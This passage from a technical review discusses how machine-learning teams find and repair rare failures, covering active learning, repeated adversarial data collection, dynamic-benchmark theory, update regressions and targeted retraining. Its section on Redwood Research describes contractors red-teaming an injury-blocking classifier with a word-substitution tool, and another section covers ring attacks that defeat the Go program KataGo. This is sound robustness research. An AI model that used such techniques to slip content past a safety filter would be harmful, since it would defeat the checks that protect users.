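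When Karamcheti and colleagues removed the least learnable half of the pool, active learning needed only a half to a third as many labels as random choice. This confirms the diagnosis, but the method isn't usable in practice because they identified the unlearnable questions by training on the whole labelled pool. Which questions are unlearnable also depends on the model. Current models that take both images and text can read a word on a car, so a question that wasn't worth labelling in 2021 may be useful today, or may not need a label.

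### Why some studies find no gain

In *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020) found that no active learning method they tested differed significantly from choosing images to label at random. They trained 25 models for each selection method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small images in 10 and 100 equally common classes. With 30 percent of CIFAR-10 labelled, random choice averaged 80.4 percent accuracy and the best other method averaged 80.3 percent.

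Better training made far more difference than better selection. A network trained on a randomly chosen 20 percent of CIFAR-10, with random image distortions and averaging over several snapshots of the network, reached 86.2 percent accuracy. Ordinary training on a random 40 percent reached only 82.6 percent. Munjal and colleagues suspect that earlier studies reported gains because they had compared active learning with poorly trained baselines. Lüth and colleagues found that, with a little tuning, models trained on randomly chosen images beat the published results of recent methods on these two datasets.

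The studies that report large gains differ from these mainly in how rare their targets were:

| Study | Frequency of the target | Score with random choice | Score with active learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mussmann and colleagues, matching questions | 1 in 300,000 | 2.8% | 32.5% |
| Coleman and colleagues, ImageNet | 1 in 500 to 1 in 900 | 43.6% | 69.5% |
| Munjal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1 in 10 | 80.4% | 80.3% |

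The scores are average precision in the first two rows and accuracy in the third, so they can be compared only within a row. A random tenth of CIFAR-10 contains hundreds of images of every class, so active learning has no new classes to find and can only refine the boundaries between them. On CIFAR-100, where the models still misclassified about half of the images, Mussmann and Liang's formula would predict no reduction in the labels needed. The formula fits CIFAR-10 less well, because selection didn't help there even though carefully trained models had an error rate of about 10 percent.

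Munjal and colleagues ran one test with unequal classes and again found no consistent advantage. But the imbalance was mild by the standards of a long tail. By their formula, the most common class was only about four and a half times as frequent as the rarest, which made up roughly 0.6 percent of the images.

Lüth and colleagues argue that people doubt active learning partly because benchmarks include too little realistically unbalanced data, on which it has a natural advantage over random choice. They also describe what they call the validation paradox. A team can't test which selection method works best on its own data without labelling a separate set for each method, which would use up the labels it hoped to save, so it has to trust results from other people's data. *nnActive* (2025), a benchmark for outlining organs and tumours in three-dimensional medical scans, reports that earlier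 studies in that field also covered too few settings to be a reliable guide.

### OpenAI's content filter

OpenAI has used active learning in a deployed filter that detects sexual, hateful, violent and other undesired text. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found self-harm in 0.04 percent of the user prompts they sampled and hateful threats in 0.017 percent. They started with almost no examples of self-harm, so they generated some with the language model GPT-3 and labelled them.

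After that, the team selected real traffic for labelling in three parallel streams: random texts, texts that the current filter scored as probably undesired, and texts with scores near 50 percent. In an experiment, the team started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds, choosing about 2,000 of 500,000 texts each time.

| Category | Share of random samples | Share of selected samples | Expected number in 6,000 samples, random and selected |
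|---|---|---|---|
| Any undesired text | 3.4% | about 40% | 206 and 2,400 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 5 and 111 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 2 and 40 |

Selection found 10 to 22 times as many examples as random sampling in every category, and it improved the filter more. For a category that occurs once in 300 texts or once in 3,000, this makes the difference between having training data and having none. At one text in 100,000, a twentyfold improvement would still yield only one example per 5,000 labels. Markov and colleagues reached this limit with some subcategories, which still had very few examples after several rounds, so they went back to having a language model write more.

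Scores for rare categories rose sharply when the team added 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic to a training set of public and machine-written text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for self-harm rose from 0.09 to 0.62, and the score for extremely graphic violence rose from 0.09 to 0.44, which is still far below the 0.94 for sexual content. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of selecting samples from the effect of having real traffic at all.

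The three streams can also miss harmful texts that the filter confidently rates as harmless, because only the random stream can select them for the training set. Hateful threats make up 0.017 percent of prompts, so a random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a one in six chance of including any, and a smaller chance of including one that the filter misses.

A separate language model can narrow this gap because it may make different mistakes from the filter. Shukla and colleagues used one to find misrouted questions, and about 23 percent of the questions it flagged were misrouted, a good yield for a rare fault. However, the team already knew what kind of fault to look for.

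The random stream can also be used to measure how well the filter works. Selected examples are unusual by design, so accuracy on them doesn't reflect accuracy in ordinary use. *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the existing ways of correcting for this and found none reliable, which makes it hard for a team to know when to stop labelling. For rare failures, measuring can take more labels than training. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure affects fewer than one case in 100,000, a team needs about 300,000 correctly labelled random cases with no failures among them. By comparison, Coleman and colleagues trained each of their ImageNet classifiers with 2,000 labels.

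## Repeated rounds of searching for failures and retraining

Active learning selects only from existing examples. In adversarial data collection, people or programs write new inputs that make the current model fail, developers retrain the model on them, and the search starts again with the new version. These experiments come closest to a controlled test of the whole loop, because researchers can choose the number of rounds and compare the result with ordinary data collection.

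### Paying people to fool a model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, ran three rounds. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given a short passage. A round went like this:

1. A paid writer received a passage and a target answer, such as "definitely correct", and wrote a statement to match.
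2. The model answered immediately. If it was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
3. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the statement, and a third settled any disagreement.
4. The researchers retrained the model on the new data, including statements it had got right, and moved on to new passages.

One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. A writer added that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. That follows from the passage, but the model answered "neither".

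In the first round, 18.3 percent of statements fooled the model and passed the check. The figure was 8.1 percent in the second round and 8.6 percent in the third, which added sources such as news and fiction. For Wikipedia passages, the only source in the first two rounds, the third-round figure was 6.9 percent. Most of the improvement came between the first two rounds, when the team also replaced the model, BERT, with the stronger RoBERTa, so it can't all be attributed to retraining.

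The scores of BERT alone, trained on more and more of the data, are easier to interpret. Guessing would score about 33 percent.

| Data added to the standard training sets | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| Round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| Rounds 1 to 3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

(The zero is by design, because the first test contains only statements that fooled this version of BERT.) Each round's data helped a lot with its own test and much less with later ones. After two rounds of extra data, BERT was still no better than chance on the third test. This suggests that the repairs did not generalize far, although the third test is a harsh measure because it consists of statements that fooled a better model.

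Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, ran four rounds of searching for failures and retraining on hate speech detection, with 20 trained annotators and about 10,000 entries a round. The share of entries that fooled the model fell from 54.7 percent to 34.3, then 27.8, then 27.7. Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate set of tests, rose from 60 to 95 percent, but in the second round the annotators had received a list of known weaknesses that overlaps with what HateCheck tests.

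The flat last round could mean that the model had stopped improving, or that the annotators were improving as fast as the model. On a fixed test made from fourth-round entries, adding the second round's data raised the score from 60.9 to 74.8 out of 100, and adding the third's raised it only to 76.0. Threats fooled the model about as often in round 4 (18.3 percent) as in round 2 (18.4 percent), and subtle abuse fooled it more often, rising from 40.1 to 44.5 percent. The overall decline in how often the model was fooled after round 2 therefore came from harmless entries that earlier models had wrongly flagged.

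### Ordinary data as a comparison

Neither team collected ordinary data alongside the adversarial data, so neither could tell what the same effort would have achieved without a model to fool. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in a single-round study, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned workers to three groups, which all wrote questions about the same pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Two groups earned a bonus for each question that fooled a model, and the third wrote questions with no model involved.

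Training on adversarial questions usually improved scores on adversarial tests. RoBERTa answered 21.9 percent of the questions on one such test exactly right after training on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 12.8 percent after training on the same number of ordinary questions. But ordinary questions usually worked better on 12 outside collections. For BERT, they were significantly better on nine, and better by more than 10 percentage points on six. On biomedical questions, BERT scored 35.1 percent after training on ordinary questions and 23.5 percent after training on questions that had fooled it.

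This probably happened because the writers stopped asking about things the model could do. In samples of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with only 50 of the questions that had fooled BERT. Ayed and Hayou warned of a similar mismatch in data pruning. Training on all the questions written to fool the model, including those that didn't, worked better than training only on those that did. Mixing in the original training data also narrowed the gap. Training only on a list of failures is therefore probably a mistake.

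### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that even three rounds were too few. Running the loop for years was impractical, so they limited the task to ten paragraphs from old books, on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and Michael Faraday's family. They asked workers to write statements that either followed from a paragraph or did not. With so little material to cover, a model could improve quickly, and a round took about a day.

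They ran three methods in parallel for 20 rounds, with different workers and 550 statements per round for each method:

- In the first group, workers wrote statements without seeing a model.
- In the second, they tried to fool a model that stayed the same throughout.
- In the third, they tried to fool a model that the team retrained after every round.

At least three other workers checked each statement, which left about 7,000 to 7,700 per method. For the final test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 statements about the same paragraphs without using a model, so the test favours none of the methods. A test made of adversarial statements would have favoured adversarial training.

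Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. Its results then leveled off, and both kinds of adversarial data overtook it. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the third group made 26 percent fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. The best adversarially trained model was right 84.4 percent of the time, which implies about 79 percent for the ordinary one. People scored 93.2 percent, so the adversarial method closed a little over a third of the gap between the ordinary model and people.

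The third group's statements were longer and more varied, and their sentences grew more complex as the model improved. They also contained fewer clues to the answer. A model that saw the statement but not the paragraph guessed correctly 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for ordinary statements. A small amount of such varied data is hard to learn from, which would explain the slow start. The slow start also fits the switch from easy to hard examples that Sorscher and colleagues found in data pruning.

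This is the best evidence that repeated rounds help, but the gains were narrow. On two outside tests, none of the three methods improved on the team's starting model, so what it learned seems to apply only to the ten paragraphs. When the team trained a different model, ALBERT, on the same data, the advantage over ordinary data shrank to about 16 percent fewer errors. Adversarial statements also cost about twice as much each, though Wallace and colleagues still judged them better value.

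The team stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy was starting to level off. By then the model had been trained on about 700 statements about each paragraph and was still wrong about one time in six, so it never reached 90% accuracy, which Karpathy calls the first nine.

### A proof that more rounds may not help

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses the loop mathematically under very favourable conditions. Testers find all the current model's failures and report them in proportion to how often they occur. Developers then train a new model on an equal mix of the original data and every failure report so far. The only imperfection is that each trained model can have an error of up to ε on its own mix. At the end, all the models vote on each answer.

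Suppose ε is 1 percent and the original data match real use. The first model is then wrong on at most 1 percent of cases. The second model is wrong on at most 1 percent of its training mix. The first model's failures make up half of that mix, so the second model gets at most 2 percent of them wrong, even if all its errors fall among them. Both models are therefore wrong on at most 2 percent of 1 percent of cases, or 0.02 percent. By the same reasoning, the third model and the first are both wrong on at most 0.03 percent of cases, and the third and the second on at most 0.06 percent.

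A vote of three goes wrong only when at least two models do, so its error is at most 0.11 percent. The general formula is 11ε², which mathematicians call "order ε²". Three rounds have cut the error at least ninefold. (If ε is above about 9 percent, the formula guarantees no improvement at all.)

After that, forgetting hinders progress. Each new report reduces every older report's share of the training mix. The eleventh model trains on 11 equal parts, so it could get 11 percent of one part wrong and still average 1 percent error if it made no mistakes on the others.

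Common failures can also mask rare ones. Suppose ε is 2 percent and each new model fails on 1 percent of cases. Every model fails on the same core of 0.01 percent, and the rest of its failures are new. The core then makes up only 1 percent of each failure report, so a new model can get it wrong every time and stay within its limit. The vote never corrects these errors because all the models make the same ones. After about 100 models, there are no new cases left to fail on, but by then each old report is only about 1 percent of the mix, so a model can fail on every case in one of them and still stay within its limit.

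Shirali and colleagues proved that, for any number of rounds and any weighting of the data, there are problems on which the vote's error can stay at ε²/8 or more. With ε at 1 percent, that is about one case in 80,000. Three rounds guarantee only that the error is at most about one in 900, so further rounds might still lower that limit by a factor of up to nearly 90. Both figures are of order ε², so the result seems to rule out more improvement than it does.

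Developers can reduce the error further, to order ε³, by running the three-round process three times and treating each trio of models as a single voter. The second trio starts from the original data plus the first trio's failures, and the third starts from all of that plus the second trio's failures. This takes nine rounds of testing, and every answer then requires nine models. A further proof shows that adding this layer cannot, in general, square the error again to give ε⁴.

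### When the labels are wrong

Label noise makes this worse by filling failure reports with cases that have no reliable answer. Suppose 5 percent of cases have random labels. Any model's predictions will differ from about half of those labels, or 2.5 percent of all cases. If the model also fails on 1 percent of cases that have a right answer, about 70 percent of its reported failures are noise. The next model then trains heavily on examples it can't learn from, as happened with the unlearnable questions that Karamcheti and colleagues found in active learning.

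The human experiments show signs of this. In the first round of *Adversarial NLI*, other people checked the apparent failures and did not confirm about 38 percent of them. In the second and third rounds, that share rose to about half. In the hate speech study, agreement among the people checking entries fell from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.52 in round 4, where 1 is full agreement. As the clear mistakes run out, writers move towards borderline cases, and checking takes up more of the budget.

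### Do the theorem and the experiment conflict?

Wallace and colleagues saw progress well beyond the third round, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem describes a worst case. Shirali and colleagues say explicitly that it does not rule out sequences of models that reach very low error. The errors in the experiment were also far above the theorem's floor. If ε were 20 percent, roughly the error with ordinary data in the experiment, the floor would be 0.5 percent, while the best model still had an error of nearly 16 percent. That model was a single model trained on all the data collected up to that point, rather than a vote among several models.

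The practical question is how often the bad sequences occur. Shirali and colleagues simulated the loop 100 times on images and 50 times on text, using only examples that a similar model had classified correctly, so that a perfect score was possible. The average error levelled off above zero in both. Runs whose early models shared failures in the way the proof describes tended to end with higher error (correlation of 0.46 for images and 0.68 for text). However, the networks had only 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, and a large pretrained model may forget much less.

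So the theorem shows only that the loop comes with no guarantee, not that it stalls. The proof's assumption that testers find every failure immediately, however rare, is probably more important for the long tail, because in the coupon-collector model waiting for rare failures takes most of the time.

### A filter that should almost never fail

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried the loop on a task where the goal was to avoid every failure. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that continued short stories by one sentence, and a classifier trained to block any sentence in which a character was injured. The researchers attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. Contractors first wrote examples by hand, then GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and finally the contractors used a tool that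 highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

After three rounds, the classifier was harder to fool. The average time to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Most of the examples that still fooled the classifier had also fooled earlier versions, so the rounds had missed these weaknesses, and retraining had caused few new ones. But a doubling is a small improvement when the aim is to have no failures. If search time were a fair measure of reliability, three rounds would have gained less than a third of a nine, where one nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate.

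Retraining brought no visible gain on randomly drawn text. Of 2,447 sentences with an injury, the original classifier missed two, and the retrained versions missed three, two and two. This test was too small to detect much. A classifier that misses two on average will miss none about 14 percent of the time, so even a perfect score would not have proved an improvement.

Much of the low failure rate came from a strict threshold. The filter blocked any sentence it scored as more than about 0.2 percent likely to contain an injury, so it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. This did little harm, because the language model could write another sentence. A strict threshold contains failures more than it fixes them, and it would be far less attractive for a car if it meant braking at a quarter of empty crossings.

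Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), later wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the team's first announcement had been too positive. A colleague using the tool had needed only about 40 minutes to get the final classifier to accept a sentence in which a man's eyes exploded and he died. Ziegler suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the contractors' writing style. The team had updated the model only once while collecting examples with the tool, and Ziegler thought that retraining after many small batches would have forced the contractors to find new tactics.

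The classifier was also small, with 304 million parameters, and a commenter got GPT-3 to spot the exploding eyes by asking it to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas, one of Ziegler's co-authors, replied that this was unsurprising because the team had designed the example to fool a different model. Finding out how reliable GPT-3 was would require searching for examples that fool GPT-3 itself.

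### Go programs that keep losing to rings

In the board game Go, programs can search for failures, and the final score shows who won, so nobody has to check labels. Players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any human, often fails to detect that a ring of its stones is about to be captured. One of the researchers learned to win this way without a computer's help.

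KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from hand-written positions with such rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions by training new attackers against them. They also ran nine rounds of attack and retraining. A program looked for a winning attack, KataGo trained against it until KataGo's results stopped improving, and the attacker then trained against the new KataGo.

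| Version of KataGo | Training against attacks | Games won by a new ring attack | Positions searched per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 97% | 4,096 |
| May 2023 | Hand-written positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | More than twice as much | 65% | 4,096 |
| May 2024 | Positions from two newer attacks added | 56% | 65,536 |
| After the nine rounds | Games against nine successive attackers | 42% | 65,536 |

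The rows are not strictly comparable, because some attackers trained for longer than others, but the pattern is clear. In the nine-round experiment, each new KataGo learned to beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95 percent of games, given enough search, and it continued to beat the earlier attackers. The next attacker then found another way to beat it. The training data included games from every earlier round, so forgetting was not the cause.

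Attacking also took much less computing power than defending. Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker, which had never encountered the intermediate versions, with less than 5 percent of the computing power used for the defended program. It won 81 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, though it did worse when KataGo searched more. The defence therefore helped, but far less than nine rounds of success against known attackers would suggest.

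Nearly all the reliable attacks used rings. They differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it, which hardly matters to a human player, who can learn the defence once and apply it to all of them. By the definition used for failure modes, this is one failure mode with one cause. KataGo apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning what they have in common. That is a warning for group repair, which depends on the model learning the shared cause and not just on developers knowing it. (One attack was different. It tricked the December 2023 version into giving away two stones for nothing, and won 91 percent of games at 512 positions per move.)

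KataGo's record in ordinary play barely suffers, because normal opponents don't set out to build rings. But an opponent who knows the trick can use it in every game, so the failure rate depends on who is playing. Programs can also search for failures among ordinary situations, as in Luo and colleagues' work on pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles. Unlike people trying to get past a content filter, pedestrians don't look for the situations in which the system still fails.

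## How far a repair spreads and what it breaks

KataGo's repairs against one ring attack generalized poorly to the next. For systems in everyday use, a repair's value depends on whether targeted data helps more than the same amount of ordinary data, whether the fix works on unseen cases of the same kind, and whether anything else gets worse.

### Targeted data against ordinary data

Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, made this comparison with a robot that navigates offices by camera. They ran it in a simulated building and kept the runs that ended in a collision. One AI model generated an explanation of each crash from a few frames around it, and a second grouped the explanations into failure modes, such as thin protruding objects, featureless walls and misjudged narrow gaps.

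The team then collected 40,000 extra training samples in the parts of the building where such features occur. The failure rate fell from 46 to 18 percent, a relative reduction of 61 percent. When 40,000 samples were collected uniformly instead, the rate fell only to 34 percent, a relative reduction of 26 percent.

The difference is large, but it comes from a single experiment that the team presents as a proof of concept. Gupta and colleagues also don't explain how they chose the test runs. If most of them took place where the robot used to crash, the test favoured the targeted data. In Karpathy's terms, going from 46 to 18 percent is about 0.4 of a nine.

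Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Centric Debugging*, ran a better-controlled test on ImageNet. They picked 160 categories that are difficult for image classifiers and collected 1,031 images that one network misclassified. For each of these images, they took the 46 most similar images with the same label from a pool of about 952,000 found through Flickr searches, then retrained the network with these added. They tested it on 719 other images that the original network had misclassified, none of which they had used to choose the new data.

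| Images added to the training set | Held-out failures now classified correctly | Accuracy on ordinary test images in the 160 categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 62.9% |
| 47,426 chosen at random from the same categories | 20.2% | 63.9% |
| 47,426 similar to known failures | 29.6% | 64.6% |
| The whole pool | 23.1% | 49.2% |

Because the original network scores zero by design, every other figure in that column looks better than it is. A network retrained on the same data makes partly different mistakes, so some old failures disappear by chance. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) reports that when a smaller network was trained twice on ImageNet, the second version correctly classified about 21 percent of the images that the first had got wrong, although it was no more accurate overall.

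The 20.2 percent for random images may therefore have little to do with the images. The benefit of targeting is closer to 9 points than to 30. Similarly, when any team retrains a model and rechecks its list of complaints, some will have gone away by luck, and new failures that aren't on the list will have appeared.

### Dividing a budget between subgroups

A team with several known weaknesses also has to decide how much data to collect for each. Collecting data only for the worst one can be a waste, because the model may be bad at it for reasons that more data won't fix, as Jiang and colleagues found with distant cars.

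*Slice Tuner* (Tae and Whang, 2020) uses a separate learning curve for each subgroup to decide how to divide the data budget. It trains the model on samples of different sizes, measures the loss on each subgroup and fits a power law to the results. It then divides the budget to minimize the overall loss, with a penalty if some subgroups do much worse than others. After buying part of the data, it fits the curves again and revises the plan.

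In one test, the system had 200 images of each of ten types of clothing and could add 6,000 more. It used 71 percent of that allowance on three types and added no images of a fourth. A version that fitted the curves only once added 2,203 images of one type, compared with 1,239 under the revised plan.

Slice Tuner had a modest advantage over simpler rules. In another test on the same images, with 3,000 to add, Slice Tuner reduced the loss from 0.472 to 0.341. Adding equal numbers of all ten types reduced it to 0.355, about nine tenths of that improvement. Slice Tuner made more difference to how evenly the model performed, reducing the average gap between a subgroup's loss and the overall loss from 0.283 to 0.173, compared with 0.230 for equal shares. On a mixture of clothing and handwritten digits, the simpler rules needed 15 to 100 percent more data to reach the same loss.

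Tae and Whang also paid people to find photographs of faces online, and the cost differed by subgroup. An image of an Indian woman took about 50 percent longer to find than one of a Black man. The difference would be far larger for a rare situation.

The method is hard to apply to the long tail because someone has to define the subgroups in advance, and each needs enough examples to fit a curve. Tae and Whang put the minimum at tens of examples, so the method can't fit a curve for a failure mode that a team has seen only twice. With 30 images per type, the curves were noisy, but the system still had a lower loss than giving each type an equal share of the new data (0.475 against 0.508).

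### Reaching unseen cases

Singla and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how far a repair spreads. On the 1,031 failures that guided the search, the network trained with similar images scored 19.5 points higher than the one trained with random images. On the held-out failures its lead was 9.5 points, so about half of the advantage carried over. This is a demanding test because the held-out images came from the same 160 categories but didn't necessarily fail for the same reasons.

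He, Ribeiro and Khani (2023), in *Targeted Data Generation*, looked at narrower groups. They used a language model that was 93.5 percent accurate at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They split a set of labelled sentence pairs in half, sorted one half into 100 groups and picked the ten where the model's error rate was highest. One group contained pairs that mean the same thing in a formal and a casual tone, such as "He seemed too self-assured" and "He is very cocky". Ten people each spent up to 90 minutes on one group, labelling similar pairs that GPT-3 suggested and keeping those the model got wrong.

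The team tested the repairs on pairs from the same groups in the other half, which nobody had used to find the groups or to write new data. Average accuracy in the ten groups rose from 60.6 to 65.0 percent, so the repairs removed about 11 percent of the errors. Five groups improved, four did not change and one got slightly worse.

When the team trained one model on the data for all ten groups, seven improved and three did not. The average was almost the same, at 64.9 percent, but the gains had moved. One group had risen from 55.6 to 66.7 percent with its own repair and was back at 55.6 percent with all ten. He and colleagues suggest that groups can teach contradictory lessons. The word "American" might go with praise in sentences about technology and with criticism in sentences about foreign relations. (Some groups seem to have had fewer than 20 test pairs, so a change of 11 points can mean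 one or two sentences.)

For a second task, judging whether film reviews are positive, GPT-3 and the human labellers also produced untargeted data, starting from randomly chosen sentences. Adding this data lowered accuracy on the two worst groups from 81.5 to 78.9 percent, while adding the same amount of data targeted at those groups raised it to 83.0 percent.

A newer system finds failures and writes the training data without human labels. In *Differences That Matter*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), from Google and Johns Hopkins University, trained an "auditor" model to make a target model answer differently from several other models. The auditor did this by writing questions about images and requesting changes to the images. When the other models agreed, the system treated their answer as correct. The trained auditor exposed a genuine error in 91 percent of 20,000 attempts, compared with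 21 percent before training.

Liu and colleagues then retrained the target, a model with 3 billion parameters, on its usual training data plus an equal number of the auditor's examples. Scores rose on all eight tasks they tested. The largest gains were on questions about charts (from 54.0 to 63.8) and diagrams (from 76.0 to 85.3). On diagrams, the retrained model scored higher than a 28-billion-parameter version, which scored 84.6.

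The tests were public benchmarks, which were independent of the auditor's examples but don't show whether the failures it found became rarer. The auditor had identified reading clocks and comparing sizes as weak points, but the study has no separate test on new clocks before and after the repair. The main comparison also lacks a model trained on the same amount of extra ordinary data. Part of the gain may come from having twice as many examples, or from copying the answers of stronger models.

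### Regressions behind a better average

Suppose a team tests the old and new versions of a model on the same 10,000 requests:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,700 | 300 |
| Old version wrong | 500 | 500 |

Suppose an update fixes 500 of 10,000 requests but breaks 300 that used to work, raising accuracy from 90 to 92 percent. An update that fixed 200 and broke none would reach the same accuracy, but customers who relied on the 300 broken requests will see this one as a step backwards. Researchers call these new failures negative flips, and their share of all cases, here 3 percent, the negative flip rate.

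Yan and colleagues measured negative flips in image classifiers, and Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) measured them in language models in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* The shares of cases fixed in the table below are calculated from the other figures.

| Update | Error before | Error after | Cases fixed | Cases broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, trained again on the same data | 30.2% | 30.3% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
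| Image classifier, twice as much data | 28.6% | 23.7% | 8.9% | 4.0% |
| Image classifier, 500 new categories added, tested on the 500 old ones | 19.3% | 23.7% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| BERT to a larger BERT, matching questions | 9.2% | 8.9% | 3.2% | 2.8% |

Doubling the data is one of the safest improvements a developer can make, but it still broke nearly one case for every two it fixed. In the last row, the update broke eight times as many cases as it added to the total number correct. Xie and colleagues found that every update they tried on four language tasks broke at least 1.98 percent of cases, while the average gain in accuracy was 1.4 points. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found the same problem in tasks where the output is a structure, such as the grammar of a sentence. Up to three in ten errors after an update were regressions, meaning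 cases the old model had gotten right, and changing the pretrained model caused more of them than adding data did.

This random change makes the repair of a rare failure hard to detect in the total number of failures. In the first row of the table, the second network's error rate on images that the first had got right was about 30 percent of its overall error rate. If the same ratio held for the invented chatbot that fails on 1,000 of 100,000 requests a month, retraining it on the same data would break about 300 requests and fix about 300 others. Repairing one of its rare failure modes would fix only one request a month. The ratio could well be lower for a system that seldom fails, but it would have to be hundreds of times lower for that repair to show up in the total.

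Starting from an existing model doesn't prevent regressions. Yan and colleagues adapted the same pretrained network twice to photographs of plants and animals, and in 7.8 percent of cases the second version was wrong where the first had been right. Updates that started from the old model's own parameters also caused regressions.

### Keeping what already worked

Yan and colleagues found that giving extra weight in training to the cases the old model got right is an unreliable way to prevent new errors. It reduced the cases broken from 6.4 to 5.7 percent on ImageNet but increased them from 7.8 to 11.1 percent on the plants and animals.

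Their own method, focal distillation, trains the new network to produce outputs close to the old one's, with extra weight on cases where the old one was right. When the new network was retrained on the same data, the method reduced the share of cases that the old network got right and the new one got wrong from 6.4 to 2.4 percent, and it barely changed the overall error.

Focal distillation works less well when the new version is supposed to be better. With twice as much data, it cut the cases broken from 4.0 to 2.9 percent, but the cases fixed also fell, from 8.9 to 6.5 percent. It lost about two repairs for every new error it prevented. That trade-off may suit a product whose customers have built their work around its current behaviour, but I expect few developers of driverless cars would accept it.

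A similar method worked better on language models. When Xie and colleagues moved from BERT to its larger version, the method reduced the share of cases that the update broke from 4.6 to 2.9 percent on average over seven tasks, and accuracy was more than a point higher than with the ordinary update.

Another option is to combine several networks, because their random differences partly cancel. When the old and new versions each combined 16 networks, only 1.7 percent of ImageNet cases broke. Each answer then requires running 16 networks, which Yan and colleagues consider impractical for large systems.

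### Recent language model updates

Current models show the same pattern. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive models grade how well passages answer search queries, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with those of human assessors. They kept the instructions the same and changed only the model.

Google's Gemini Flash Lite 3.5 matched the human grade more often than version 3.1 did, by 7 points on one set of queries and 3 on another. But it also got 5.7 percent of cases wrong that the older version had graded correctly. The small update from Gemini Flash 3.7 to 3.8 introduced such errors in 2.3 percent of cases, though overall accuracy hardly changed.

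When OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, agreement with the human grades fell from 56 to 36 percent on the first set. Yu and colleagues report that the change made 28 percent of the older model's correct grades wrong, but their accuracy figures are only possible if this is 28 percent of all grades, which would be nearly half of the correct ones. GPT-5 Mini is generally more capable, so agreement probably fell because the instructions suited the older model. With different instructions, which break the grading into smaller questions, agreement rose slightly.

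Neighbouring grades are easy to confuse, and the human assessors surely made some mistakes, so not every flip is a serious failure. The companies also changed these models for many reasons at once, so the figures measure what a customer experiences after an update but can't isolate the side effects of a particular repair.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, used tasks with clearer right answers to examine six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 29 points. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On a set of 164 programming problems, the new version in each of five updates failed 10 to 17 problems that the older version had solved. The older versions had solved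 only 43 to 125 of the problems compared.

Sheng and Lu found that the old model's low confidence predicts regressions fairly well for multiple-choice questions but hardly at all for programming. This suggests that regressions in programming are not simply cases that the old model had barely got right. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of requests back to the old model. This raised accuracy by 1.8 points in the best of the examples they highlight, but in the others the old model's own mistakes cancelled out most or all of the benefit.

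A team can therefore find most regressions only by testing for them, and it can't test for cases it has never thought of. Rerunning a list of past failures at every release catches known problems that return, but it misses new failures on requests that had always worked, because nobody had any reason to put those requests on the list.

### When the new data does the damage

A repair can do harm beyond random change, because the added data can teach the model something wrong. In Singla and colleagues' experiment, adding the whole Flickr pool cut accuracy in the 160 categories from 62.9 to 49.2 percent. The pool was 20 times as large as a careful selection but gave far worse results, because many images found by searching for a category's name don't show the object. The average over all 1,000 ImageNet categories fell by only 1.4 points, so a team watching that average could have missed most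 of the damage.

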